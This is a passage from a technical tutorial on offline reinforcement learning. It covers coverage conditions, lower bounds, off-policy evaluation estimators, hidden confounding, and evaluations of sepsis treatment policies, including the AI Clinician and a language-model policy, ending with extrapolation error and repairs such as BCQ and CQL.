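Each prediction is calculated from values that already include penalties, so a poorly recorded state lowers the value of every action that leads to it. Even if the log has hundreds of records of starting vasopressin early, that action still gets a low score if few patients are recorded in the hours that follow.

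Let π_c be any policy we want to compare with. If the intervals hold, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

ρ(π_c) − ρ(π̂) ≤ 2 · Σ_t γ^t · E[ b(s_t, a_t) ]

where π_c, and not the learned policy, determines the states and actions in the expectation. The factor 2 arises because a prediction may be too low by b before the algorithm subtracts b again. Only penalties along π_c's own path count, so the learner competes with every policy that the log covers well. If the log does not cover the best policy, the guarantee still holds against the best of the others. The logging policy is always among them, with a coefficient of 1.

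For the robot, the penalty can be the half-width from Hoeffding's inequality, with a total error probability of 5 per cent shared among the twenty state-action pairs. For a pair with N records, this is 1.83/√N. With 1,024,000 attempts, the log has about 1,000 records of the tenth correct move, and the bound puts the learned policy within 0.38 of the perfect one on a scale from 0 to 1. The tenth move contributes 0.12 of that 0.38. In the forgiving version of the task, the bound is 0.05 for the same number of attempts. With a tenth as many attempts, the bound for the strict task exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

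A related algorithm keeps every value function that is consistent with the log and rates each policy by the lowest value among them. Its guarantee has the form

ρ(π_c) − ρ(π̂) ≲ (V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( C_{π_c} · ln(|F|·|Π| / δ) / n )

where Π is the set of candidate policies. The comparison policy's coefficient has taken the place of the largest one. This algorithm needs a difficult optimization, while pessimistic value iteration needs a valid penalty at every pair. We know how to compute such a penalty for tables and linear models. For neural networks, practitioners often treat the last layer as a set of linear features and use the linear formula, but the proof does not extend to this.

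### When features take the place of counts

The concentrability coefficient does not account for relationships between state-action pairs. Suppose doses A to D are 10, 20, 30 and 40 milligrams, and the recovery rate is a straight-line function of the dose. Each dose has a feature vector φ = (1, dose), and every record helps estimate the line. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the log. For a single decision, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ replaces the concentrability coefficient.

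| Everyone receives | Concentrability coefficient | Coverage under a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| A, 10 mg | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| B, 20 mg | 10 | 8.7 |
| C, 30 mg | 251 | 35 |
| D, 40 mg | infinite | 81 |

Dose D now has a finite value although nobody has received it. The fitted line puts its recovery rate at 0.89, with the precision that about 12 direct records would give. These results depend on the assumption that recovery rate changes linearly with dose. If the drug becomes toxic above 30 milligrams, the estimate is badly wrong, and no record in the log would show it.

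*Feature coverage* requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ to be well above zero, which means the records vary in every direction of the feature space. If every patient had received 10 milligrams, the eigenvalue would be zero and any slope would fit. The linear version of pessimistic value iteration uses the same matrix in its penalty, which is β·√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ / n) apart from a small correction, where β sets the confidence level. D's penalty is therefore between eight and nine times A's.

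A more general measure applies to any set of functions F. Jiang and Xie define what we can call the Bellman-error shift coefficient:

max over f in F of (average squared Bellman error of f under π) / (average squared Bellman error of f over the log)

It is never larger than C_π, and it can be finite when C_π is infinite, because it includes only the errors that functions in F can make. An even smaller version squares the average error under π instead of averaging the squares. With linear features, the log then has to cover only π's average feature vector. If the result is a straight-line function of dose, giving half the patients 10 milligrams and half 30 has the same average result as giving everyone 20. Data around 20 milligrams are therefore enough to estimate the value of the whole policy, though they do not make the estimates for individual doses accurate.

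For tasks with several steps, all these measures depend on Bellman completeness. Pessimistic value iteration usually needs a stronger form, in which reward plus discounted next value lies in F whatever function we start from. With linear features, this means assuming that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. Adding functions to F can break completeness, because the update of an added function may fall outside the set. In ordinary regression, by contrast, enlarging the set cannot make the best fit worse.

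### Correct features and still too little data

*Realizability* means that F contains the true value function. Without completeness, realizability and feature coverage are enough for a single decision, but Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that they are not enough for many steps. With d features and H steps, estimating the value of a policy can require on the order of (d/2)^H records, even if the value function of every policy is exactly linear in the features and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is 1/d, the highest possible for feature vectors of length at most 1.

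With d = 8 and H = 10, their construction has two actions and 50 states, with four ordinary states and one special state at each step. From a special state, both actions lead to the next special state. From an ordinary state, one action leads to the next special state and the other leads to the state's counterpart at the next step. The ordinary states give no reward until the last step, where the reward is +1 or −1 with an average of r₀. The feature vector of each special state is half the sum of four ordinary ones. Those four states have equal values, so linearity gives the special state twice the value of each. An ordinary state from which the robot moves to the next special state has the same value as that special state. The value therefore doubles at every step back from the end, and the special state at the start has a value of 1,024 · r₀.

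The log contains all the ordinary states and both actions equally often, so feature coverage is perfect, but it has no record of an action taken in a special state. The starting state is worth 0 when r₀ is 0, but 1 when r₀ is 1/1,024. In the log, the two cases differ only in the last step's rewards, and telling a fair coin from one with a bias that small takes about a million tosses. Least-squares regression gives an unbiased estimate here, but it multiplies the error in r₀ by 1,024, and Wang and colleagues prove that every other method also needs an exponential amount of data.

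Counting the logged actions in each state would have revealed the problem, because the log includes transitions into the special states but no actions taken in them. Every policy that starts in a special state therefore has an infinite concentrability coefficient, and only the linearity assumption connects it to the data. Completeness fails in the construction because the special states' rewards fit the features only when the later values are exactly right.

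Wang and colleagues give two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to have both completeness and feature coverage. The second is to evaluate a target policy close to the logged behaviour. If the next step's features under that policy have at most C_h times as much weight in any direction as those in the log, the error bound grows with the product of the C_h. Over ten steps, a C_h of 2 at each step gives a product of 1,024, so each C_h has to be close to 1 to keep the bound small.

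Discounting does not remove the difficulty. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) describes a similar hard case whenever d·γ² exceeds 1. At a discount factor γ of 0.95, that means two or more features. In this case, the data needed grows exponentially with d even when feature coverage is perfect. If the smallest eigenvalue falls from 1/d to γ²/d, which is about 10 per cent lower at γ = 0.95, no amount of logged data is enough.

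Realizability is not sufficient even when the concentrability coefficient is small. Jiang and Xie report that Foster and colleagues proved this for logs of separately drawn transitions. If the log instead contains complete trajectories from a logging policy, a polynomial amount of data is enough, according to Che, provided that the log covers all policies and every policy's value function is linear in the features.

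### Knowing the best values without knowing a safe choice

Many practical methods, such as conservative Q-learning, estimate only Q*, the value function of the best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that three assumptions are not enough for such methods, even together: F contains Q*, F is Bellman complete, and the log covers the best policy.

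In their example, the learner first chooses between u and v. One gives a slightly higher average reward, by Δ, and eventually leads to state B, while the other leads to state A. The learner does not know which is which. In both states the log contains only action z, which gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. State A is also worth 1 under the best policy, because one of two untried actions there gives 1, but the other gives −2. The optimal values of u and v therefore differ only by Δ, but a learner that should keep to z gets 1 less in A than in B.

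It is hard to learn from the log where each first move eventually leads. Each first move leads to one of many intermediate states, and separate records show where each intermediate state leads. The learner can connect the two steps only when the same intermediate state appears in both kinds of record, which takes about √|S| records. Otherwise it has to detect the difference Δ in the first reward, which takes about 1/Δ² records, or 10,000 if Δ is 0.01. The set F contains only four functions, and the best policy's concentrability coefficient is at most 2.

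This rules out any general guarantee in which the amount of data depends only on the coefficient, the size of F, the number of steps and the desired accuracy. A variant of the proof extends the result to logs of complete trajectories. The result does not contradict the guarantee for pessimism with single-policy coverage, because that guarantee assumes that F contains the value function of every candidate policy. Such a set would include the value of going to A and then choosing z.

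Liu and colleagues also show that the form of pessimism matters. Suppose two value functions are still plausible. In the first, action x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. In the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. Some methods pick the function whose best action has the lowest value, then take that action. Here they would choose y, and lose 1 if the first function is true. A method that picks the action with the highest worst-case value would choose x, and lose at most 0.02.

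Learning from Q* is possible with one additional condition on the decision and one on the estimate. Any condition in the left column of this table works with any condition in the right column, and seven of the nine combinations are new.

| Keeps the decision safe | Keeps the value estimate accurate |
|---|---|
| A clear gap between the best and second-best action in every state | Bellman completeness |
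| For continuous actions, a value that falls off steeply enough away from the best action | A set of functions that contains the true ratio of the best policy's visits to the log's |
| A penalty in the objective for departing from a reference policy | Bellman errors with a low-dimensional structure (low Bellman rank), and a log with two independent records from each of many policies that covers the best policy's features |

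A smaller gap still requires more data. With a penalty, the loss shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is the best policy's coefficient. However, Liu and colleagues measure this loss on the penalized objective, which scores a policy partly on how close it stays to the reference policy.

### What people can compute from the log

| Quantity | Can we compute it from the log? |
|---|---|
| Visit counts, the matrix Σ, the linear penalty for a given β | Yes |
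| C_π for a single decision | Yes, from each action's share |
| C_π for many steps | No, it depends on where π's actions lead |
| Bellman-error shift coefficient | No, for the same reason |
| Realizability and completeness | Not in general |
| The gap between the best and second-best action | No, it depends on the true Q* |

We could estimate C_π by fitting a model of the environment and simulating π in it, but the model is least reliable where the log has few records, which is also where the ratio is large. Pessimistic value iteration avoids this problem because its penalties do not require C_π, and we need the coefficient only to assess how good the result will be.

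We can sometimes put an upper limit on coverage measures. If we have a full list of the states and every pair appears in the log, C_π is at most one divided by the smallest share in the log, because no visit share exceeds 1. With linear features of length at most 1, the linear coverage measures for every policy are at most one divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. In Wang and colleagues' construction this limit is 8, even though learning requires about a million records. The limit is correct, but the guarantee that uses it also requires completeness, which fails in that construction.

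Steier recommends checking both coverage and the model before deployment. To check the model, practitioners fit value functions to data from a random policy and test whether the Bellman errors on held-out records grow with the number of steps. A check on held-out records from Wang and colleagues' log would miss the problem because none of those records starts in a special state.

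## Estimating an alternative policy from the log

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how a policy would perform from records made under a different one. A hospital can use it to estimate how patients would fare under a new dosing rule before adopting it. In the dosing log, the estimate can be a simple average. If a rule gives half the patients dose A and the other half dose C, the recorded recovery rates of 0.70 and 1.00 average to 0.85. When treatment takes many steps, few recorded cases match the new policy from start to finish, so evaluators usually reweight the records to resemble what it would have produced.

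### Importance sampling

Write μ(a|s) for the probability that the logging policy takes action a in state s. The ward's clinicians gave dose C to 0.4 per cent of patients and the new rule would give it to 50 per cent, so each record of C has to count 125.5 times. A record of A counts 0.56 times, and a record of B doesn't count at all. To see where these weights come from, multiply and divide by μ in the formula for the value of a decision:

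Σ_a π(a|s) · Q(s,a) = Σ_a μ(a|s) · [ π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ] · Q(s,a)

The left side is the value of the target policy π. The right side is an average over the logging policy's choices, with each result multiplied by the weight w = π(a|s)/μ(a|s). *Importance sampling* therefore estimates the value of π as the average of w·r over the log. For the ward, this estimate is (900 × 0.558 × 0.70 + 4 × 125.5 × 1.00) / 1,004, which is again 0.85.

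The division requires μ(a|s) to be above zero for every action that π might take. This is called the support condition, or overlap. A new rule can therefore drop actions that clinicians used but cannot add any they never used.

A whole trajectory has a probability under π that multiplies the chance of the starting state, the chance of each action and the chance of each next state. Its probability under μ has the same factors except for the actions. In the ratio of the two, everything about the patient's response cancels, leaving

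W = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / μ(a_t|s_t)

The evaluator multiplies each trajectory's total reward by W and averages the results. The method's main advantage is that it needs no model of how patients respond to treatment. The drawback is that W is a product with one factor for each decision.

Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the target policy is a fixed plan. Each step contributes a factor to the trajectory's importance weight, which is 2 if the recorded action matches the plan and 0 if it doesn't. The weight is therefore 2^20, about 1.05 million, if all 20 actions match, and zero otherwise. A log of 10,000 trajectories has about a 1 per cent chance of containing a match. If there is no match, the estimate is 0. If one trajectory matches and ends in a reward of 1, the estimate is about 105, although the true value cannot exceed 1.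 The method is unbiased because the estimates would average to the true value over many such logs, but a hospital has only one. The exponential growth of the weights with the number of steps is called the *curse of horizon*.

### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* measures how much a set of weights has shrunk the log:

n_e = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single record has all the weight. For the rule that splits patients between A and C, it is 15.9, so the reweighted log of 1,004 patients is about as informative as 16 equally weighted patients. For a rule that splits them between A and B, it is 360, and for one that gives everyone C, it is 4.

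In the ward, each patient contributes between 0 and w_i/n to the estimate, so Hoeffding's inequality gives exactly the same formula for the interval as before, with n_e in place of N. The half-width for the A and C rule is √(3.69 / (2 × 15.9)), or 0.34, so the recovery rate could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.

Over many steps, n_e is roughly n divided by the average of W² under the logging policy. In the coin-tossing log, if the target policy chooses the first action with probability p, each step multiplies that average by 2p² + 2(1 − p)².

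| Target policy's probability of the first action | Factor per step | What 10,000 trajectories of 20 steps are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 1.04 | about 4,560 |
| 70% | 1.16 | about 510 |
| 90% | 1.64 | about 0.5 |
| 100% | 2.00 | about 0.01 |

A log can be used to evaluate a policy that differs slightly from past practice at every step, but not one that differs sharply. The last two rows also show how n_e can mislead. Its formula never gives less than 1 on an actual log with any weight in it, so a log with a reported value of 1 or 2 may be worth far less than that.

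This problem can arise even with a single decision. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft support program that logged the probability of each choice it made. Suppose such a program has 20 possible actions, takes its preferred one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random. If a new policy chooses that preferred action in half of the situations and a different one in the rest, the log's effective sample size is only 1 per cent of its actual size. The team found that penalizing new policies for departing from the logging policy could increase the effective sample size fivefold, with little effect on the average reward.

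### Other estimators, and what they do with an empty row

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the 20-step example, a single match with a reward of 1 gives an estimate of 1 instead of 105. The estimate always stays within the range of the recorded rewards. It is biased in small logs, but the bias disappears as the log grows if the support condition holds.

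*Fitted-Q evaluation* uses no weights. It starts with a value estimate of zero everywhere. For each record it computes r + γ·Σ_a′ π(a′|s′)·Q̂(s′,a′), fits a new Q̂ to these numbers, and repeats until the estimate settles. The policy's estimated value is the average of Q̂ over the starting states, with actions weighted by π. This avoids the product of ratios, but it relies on the fitted function being right for actions that π takes but clinicians rarely took. It also needs conditions such as Bellman completeness. Wang and colleagues proved that without such conditions, errors can double at every step.

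*Doubly robust* estimation combines a fitted model with weights. For a single decision, Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, gives it as

(1/n) · Σ_i [ Σ_a π(a|s_i)·Q̂(s_i,a) + w_i·( r_i − Q̂(s_i,a_i) ) ]

The first part is the model's prediction for the target policy. The second adds the model's errors on the recorded actions, reweighted to the target policy. These errors average to zero if the model is correct, whatever the weights are. If the weights are correct, the second part cancels the model's errors in the first on average. Over many steps, the correction at each step uses the product of all the ratios up to that point, so the curse of horizon still applies, though the weights multiply smaller errors when the model is good.

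None of these methods can supply a missing record. For example, a rule might give half the ward's patients dose B and half dose D. The log has no records of D, so the 0.89 recovery rate for that dose is only the straight-line model's prediction.

| Method | Estimate for half B, half D | What it amounts to for D |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.375 | nobody recovers |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.75 | the same as B |
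| Straight-line model | 0.83 | 0.89, from the line |
| Doubly robust with that model | 0.82 | 0.89, from the line |

In general, according to Tamano, the bias of importance sampling without support depends on how often the target policy takes the unrecorded actions, and the bias of the doubly robust estimate depends on the model's error for those actions. In this example, the effective sample size does not reveal the missing support. It is 100, because 100 patients received B and all have equal weights. The problem is visible in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5 because half of the actions the policy would take have no matching record in the log.

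A weighted estimate is even less reliable when it is also used to choose the policy. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) gives an example in which half of the starting situations offer a reward of 1 for one right action and 0 for the others. In the other half, every action earns either −1 or −5. The best possible average is 0. If the log is small and contains a single reward of 1, a policy can choose that action where it worked and an unrecorded action wherever the recorded ones scored badly. All the bad records then have zero weight, and the estimate is 1. The policy has gained nothing in those situations and may well receive the −5. Holding back part of the data doesn't reliably expose the error, because the policy can avoid the bad records there too. The proposed remedy is to allow an action only if the log contains an example of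 it in a similar state.

### Bounds without support

We can estimate a rule's value as a range instead of a single number. For the rule that splits patients evenly between B and D, the half on B contributes 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The half on D contributes between 0 and 0.5, since a recovery rate lies between 0 and 1. The rule's value is therefore between 0.375 and 0.875. Allowing for sampling error with Hoeffding's interval for B widens this range to between 0.307 and 0.943. A million more records of B would make the sampling error negligible, but the range would still be at least 0.5 wide because half the patients would receive D.

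Assumptions can narrow it. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that similar people respond similarly to the same action. If m(x) is the average result for people with characteristics x, then m may change by at most L per unit of distance. Each person x_j in the part of the data where the logging policy did use the action then limits what can happen to someone outside it:

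max_j [ m̂(x_j) − L·d(x,x_j) ] ≤ m(x) ≤ min_j [ m̂(x_j) + L·d(x,x_j) ]

Here d is the distance and m̂ is an estimate fitted to the recorded cases. Suppose a hospital has given a drug only to patients aged 60 or under, and 80 per cent recovered at every age. If the recovery rate changes by at most one percentage point per year of age, it lies between 70 and 90 per cent for patients aged 70, and between 55 and 100 per cent for those aged 85. Khan and colleagues prove that, given enough data, no method can obtain tighter bounds from the same assumption.

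They tested the bounds on visits to the front page of Yahoo in 2009, when the site chose its featured article at random from a pool. To simulate a site that withheld the less promising articles from readers who seemed unlikely to click, they discarded the records in which such readers were shown those articles. They then used the remaining records to evaluate policies that withheld those articles from fewer readers. Between 4 and 17 per cent of the cases lacked support in the remaining records. With L set to 1, the intervals were 73.5 to 91.5 per cent narrower than those based only on the fact that a click is 0 or 1. The fitted model on its own overestimated the policies' click rates.

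L is difficult to choose because the data give only a minimum. It must be at least as large as the steepest change in m̂ between recorded cases, but the response could change faster where there are no records. Khan and colleagues recommend starting from the decision and finding how large L can be while still supporting it. One of their policies was sure to reach a click rate of 4.5 per cent as long as L was at most 0.5, and people who know the site could then judge whether that limit was plausible.

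This method can't help with dose D, because no patient of any kind has received it. The ward would have to assume that similar *doses* have similar effects. If the recovery rate changes by at most one percentage point per milligram, and B's rate is 0.75 at 20 milligrams, then D's rate at 40 milligrams is between 0.55 and 0.95. The rule that splits patients between B and D is then worth between 0.65 and 0.85. But dose C's recorded rate is 25 points above B's, though the doses differ by only 10 milligrams, so either C's four patients were lucky or the assumption is wrong.

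### Sepsis in the intensive care records

The sepsis records from intensive care have all these problems. In the study by Gottesman and colleagues, the learned policies tended to give the sickest patients minimal treatment, which an evaluation method should have flagged as dubious. To test whether it would, the team divided the patients' states into 750 clusters, randomly split the patients into a training set of 80 per cent and a test set of 20 per cent, learned a policy on the first and estimated its value on the second. They did this 50 times. Survival scored +100 and death −100, discounted by 0.95 for each four-hour step.

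If the average stay is 13 steps and a share m of patients die, a policy is worth roughly 0.95^13 × 100 × (1 − 2m). The 21 per cent mortality under the clinicians gives a value of about 30, and no deaths would give about 51. A model fitted to the training data put the learned policy at 50 or more, which would mean that almost every patient would survive. An estimate of 70 would require no deaths and a fall in the average stay to about seven steps.

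The estimators that use weights did no better. Those that divide by the number of patients gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. One of them, per-decision importance sampling, weights each reward only by the choices made before it. This helps when some rewards come earlier, but here the only reward comes at the end. The estimators that divide by the sum of the weights gave believable values, but these varied widely from one split to the next. The learned policy seemed better than the clinicians' under the weighted doubly robust estimate, but that estimate uses the same kind of model that had predicted no deaths. Without the model, the advantage disappeared, and the policy that seemed best was never to give fluids or vasopressors.

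That last result occurs because a policy of never treating gives zero weight to any patient who received either treatment. The remaining patients are those whom clinicians saw no need to treat, and most of them survive. No severely ill patients went untreated, so dividing by the sum of the weights applies the healthy patients' outcomes to the severely ill as well. Weighted importance sampling gave dose D the recovery rate of B in the ward for the same reason.

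The weights show how little data the estimates used. In a test set of 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size, though the usual formula gives the same number or a smaller one. These patients were also unusual, staying for an average of 3.7 steps. Even for a policy that always takes the clinicians' most common action, only 167 patients matched. The team suggests evaluating policies that spread their recommendations over several treatments, so that more records have some weight, and keeping to policies that resemble what clinicians do.

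Some researchers had tested policies more directly by plotting mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The plots are U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses agree. This is not strong evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues got the same shape for a policy that picks treatments at random and for one that never treats anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the doses the policies recommended were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so a large difference mainly indicated a very sick patient.

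### Hidden confounding

Every method so far relies on our assumption that treatment choices in the dosing log did not depend on anything relevant outside the recorded state. On a real ward they often do. A nurse may call for a vasopressor because a patient looks grey, but the log has no column for that observation. This is hidden confounding, and it can make a helpful drug look harmful.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, but half are much sicker than the rest. A drug raises the recovery rate from 80 to 90 per cent in the mild cases and from 40 to 50 per cent in the severe ones. Clinicians can see who is sicker, and they give the drug to 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones.

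| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 400 | 100 | 290 of 500 (58%) |
| Untreated | 100 | 400 | 360 of 500 (72%) |

In the log, the drug appears to lower the recovery rate by 14 percentage points, but it actually raises it by 10. Importance sampling does not correct this error. The recorded chance of treatment is one half, so every treated patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimated recovery rate for treating everyone is 58 per cent instead of the true 70. The usual checks do not reveal the problem, since the average weight is 1, the effective sample size is 500, and both treatments have ample support. A log ten times as large would make the estimate more precise but still about 12 points too low.

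If the log recorded severity, the weights would be 1.25 for treated severe cases and 5 for treated mild ones, and the estimate would be 70 per cent. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test on the log can establish that it includes everything that mattered. People who know how clinicians decide have to judge this, and for a sequence of treatments they must do so at every step. A recorded factor can also be lost when programmers compress a patient's history into a state. For example, they could summarize vasopressor treatment by the last dose, the total dose or the times of all the doses, and the wrong summary may omit what the doctor was reacting to. A log like the support program's doesn't have this problem, because a computer drew each action with a known probability. This is one reason to design data collection in advance.

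### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018 and evaluated with weighted importance sampling. Jeter and others objected that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the clinicians by the same method. Komorowski and colleagues agreed in reply that this estimate keeps only the healthiest patients, and dismissed it for that reason. They denied that their own policy benefits in the same way. If it did, they argued, it would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than clinicians gave.

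This answers part of the objection, since the AI Clinician is clearly not a no-drug policy. But the patients whose treatment matches a policy can be unusual in other ways. The 25 matching patients in the Gottesman study, for example, had short stays. Ruling this out would require comparing the patients who had most of the weight with all the others, and the policy's average recommended doses don't provide that comparison.

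The critics had also asked how well the underlying model fits. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient stays under the clinicians' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data. The agreement is good, but it tests the model on the choices clinicians made most often. Its predictions for a different policy depend on transitions with fewer records.

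The reply is more convincing on other points. Jeter and others tried to reproduce the results using their own model and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Such a group can't show when to start a treatment, which is among the hardest decisions. The reply also acknowledges a flaw in the plots of mortality against dose difference. They use the average gap for each patient, so someone who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counts as having followed the recommendation exactly. Komorowski and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that needs prospective testing and is far from ready to direct treatment.

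### A language model's treatment policy

Newer work has the same difficulty. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. At each step, their system draws eight suggestions from the model, ranks them using a separate value estimate learned from patient outcomes, and takes the best. It favors suggestions on which the two halves of the estimate roughly agree.

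Importance weights require the exact probability of every action, which free text doesn't provide. The team therefore restricted the language model's output to valid dose codes and derived the probability that an action wins:

π(a) = F(a)^8 − F⁻(a)^8

F(a) is the total probability that the language model gives to a and all lower-ranked actions, and F⁻(a) is the same total without a. If the language model gives an action a probability of 0.3, the final policy takes it 94 per cent of the time when it is ranked top, and less than once in 10,000 decisions when it is ranked bottom. Selection thus makes the policy very different from the clinicians' own, even though all its suggestions come from an imitation of them.

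On 500 patients held out of training, the weighted doubly robust estimate for the new policy was 0.881, and the estimate for the clinicians was 0.667. Survival scores 1 and death −1, before discounting. The difference is 0.214, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Fitted-Q evaluation also favoured the new policy, by 0.118.

The team published diagnostics with these results. The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and a single patient had two thirds of the total weight at the end of the trajectories. To control the weights, the team had limited each step's ratio to between 1/20 and 20, and this changed 47 per cent of the ratios. Removing the limit hardly changed the estimate, which became 0.877. But the same estimator gave random treatment a value of −1.5 and an earlier version of the new policy a value of 1.02, both of which are impossible on this scale.

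If we convert the estimate to mortality as Gottesman and colleagues did, a value of 0.881 corresponds to roughly 2 to 4 per cent, depending on how we allow for length of stay. The actual mortality among these patients was 15.2 per cent. It would be extraordinary if changing the doses of two existing treatments prevented three quarters or more of the deaths. A much more likely explanation is that the correction in the doubly robust estimate depends on very few patients.

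Pei and colleagues describe the values as estimates under their protocol, not treatment effects, and don't present the gain as a reduction in mortality. They write that exact action probabilities make off-policy evaluation applicable but not precise. They also point out that other methods have low effective sample sizes. A simple network trained only to copy the clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small differences from the estimated clinician policy multiply over the stay, and a 2024 study they cite by Lee and colleagues had 3.3 from 2,531 admissions. They regard the agreement between the doubly robust and fitted-Q estimates as more informative than either alone, but acknowledge that both use the same fitted values, so an error in those can affect both. Their interval comes from resampling the same 500 patients with all the fitted models held fixed, so it leaves out the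 uncertainty from training those models. They say that any clinical use would first require prospective evaluation.

Their second test, on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, covered only the vasopressor dose. To get adequate overlap, they blended every policy with the clinicians' own until no ratio exceeded 20 and the effective sample size was at least a tenth of the number of validation patients. The new policy's estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Random treatment, blended in the same way, scored the same as the clinicians. With enough of the clinicians' behaviour mixed in to make the estimates stable, the log was not enough to distinguish either the new policy or partly random dosing from current practice.

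## Why learned values are too high outside the log

Fitted-Q evaluation estimates the value of a policy that people have already chosen. A program can use nearly the same procedure to find a policy of its own. Instead of averaging Q̂(s′,a′) over the actions that a given policy would take, it uses the highest Q̂ among all the actions:

target = r + γ · max_a′ Q̂(s′,a′)

With this change, the procedure becomes *fitted Q-iteration*, the offline form of Q-learning. The reward r and the next state s′ come from the log, but the maximum is over every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took there. For those actions, Q̂ is an extrapolation, and the log contains no data to correct it.

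### From an error of 1 to an error of 99

Suppose every reward is zero, so the true value of every action is 0. In each state the log contains one action and lacks ten others. The fitted value of each missing action is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the rest. These errors average to zero, but their maximum is +1 unless all ten are negative, which happens once in 1,024 times. The expected maximum is therefore 1 − 2/1,024, or 0.998. (Including the recorded action changes only the third decimal place.)

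With a discount factor of 0.99, the next update gives the recorded action a target of 0.988. The log can't contradict this, because it contains only the immediate reward and the next state. If Q̂ is a neural network, raising the values of recorded actions usually raises those of similar unrecorded ones too. Assume it raises them equally, and that each new fit is again wrong by 1 in either direction. The overestimate b for recorded actions then follows

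b_new = 0.99 · (b + 0.998)

The overestimate reaches 9.4 after ten updates and 63 after a hundred, and it levels off at about 99. If rewards could be at most 1 per step, no policy could be worth more than 100, so the program's estimate ends up close to the maximum even though no policy can earn any reward in this task. With a discount factor of 0.9, the overestimate would level off at 9.

The overestimate's growth depends on the network carrying each increase over to the missing actions. In a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair, the errors for the missing actions would stay at +1 or −1, and the overestimate would stop growing at about 0.99.

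A program that learns by trial would take the overrated action, receive no reward and lower its estimate, but a program with a fixed log can't try the action and so never gets the result.

### Two learners with the same data

Thrun and Schwartz had described the upward bias of such maxima by 1993. According to Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup were the first to demonstrate the offline failure experimentally, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). They used a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, and DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate Q and another to choose actions with high Q.

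In one experiment, two copies of the algorithm learned at the same time from the same records, but only one copy controlled the robot. The other copy did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the active copy stayed stable. The active copy's errors got corrected because the records showed the results of its own choices. Data quality can't explain the difference, since both copies had identical data.

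More varied data did not solve the problem. The team trained a learner for a million steps, adding large random disturbances to its actions to cover as many situations as possible, and then trained a new copy on the complete log. The new copy's estimates were unstable, and it performed poorly. A learner trained on a million steps from an expert soon chose actions the expert had not taken, its estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

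Fujimoto and colleagues named the problem *extrapolation error*. They traced it to missing records, to transition probabilities estimated from too few samples, and to training that prioritises accuracy where the log has the most data rather than where the new policy goes. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar failure on several Atari games, where existing algorithms trained on the log of a single policy did worse than that policy. The algorithms that performed best also had stable value estimates.

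### Four repairs

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, limits the maximum to actions that resemble recorded ones. A network learns to generate such actions, a second network adjusts each candidate slightly, and the program takes the candidate with the highest Q̂. With one candidate and no adjustment this is imitation, and with many candidates and large adjustments it approaches ordinary Q-learning. In the version for a short list of actions, a model G(a|s) estimates the logging policy, and the program chooses

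argmax Q̂(s,a) over the actions with G(a|s) ≥ κ · max_a′ G(a′|s)

The same restriction applies to the maximum in the target. In the dosing log, B is 11 per cent as common as A, and C is 0.4 per cent as common. With κ = 0.1 the program chooses B, and with κ = 0.3 only A is left. SPIBB sets its threshold on counts, but κ applies to shares, as does the AI Clinician's 5 per cent threshold, so an action can pass either of these two with few records.

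In the Hopper experiments and similar ones on other simulated robots, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the logging policy every time. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that a tabular version can't do worse than the logging policy from any recorded state, provided the log contains only complete trajectories and the environment is deterministic. That guarantee doesn't cover patients, whose responses are not deterministic. A κ of 0.004 would also allow dose C again, based on four recoveries.

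*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) keeps the maximum and lowers the values that go into it. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error and minimize

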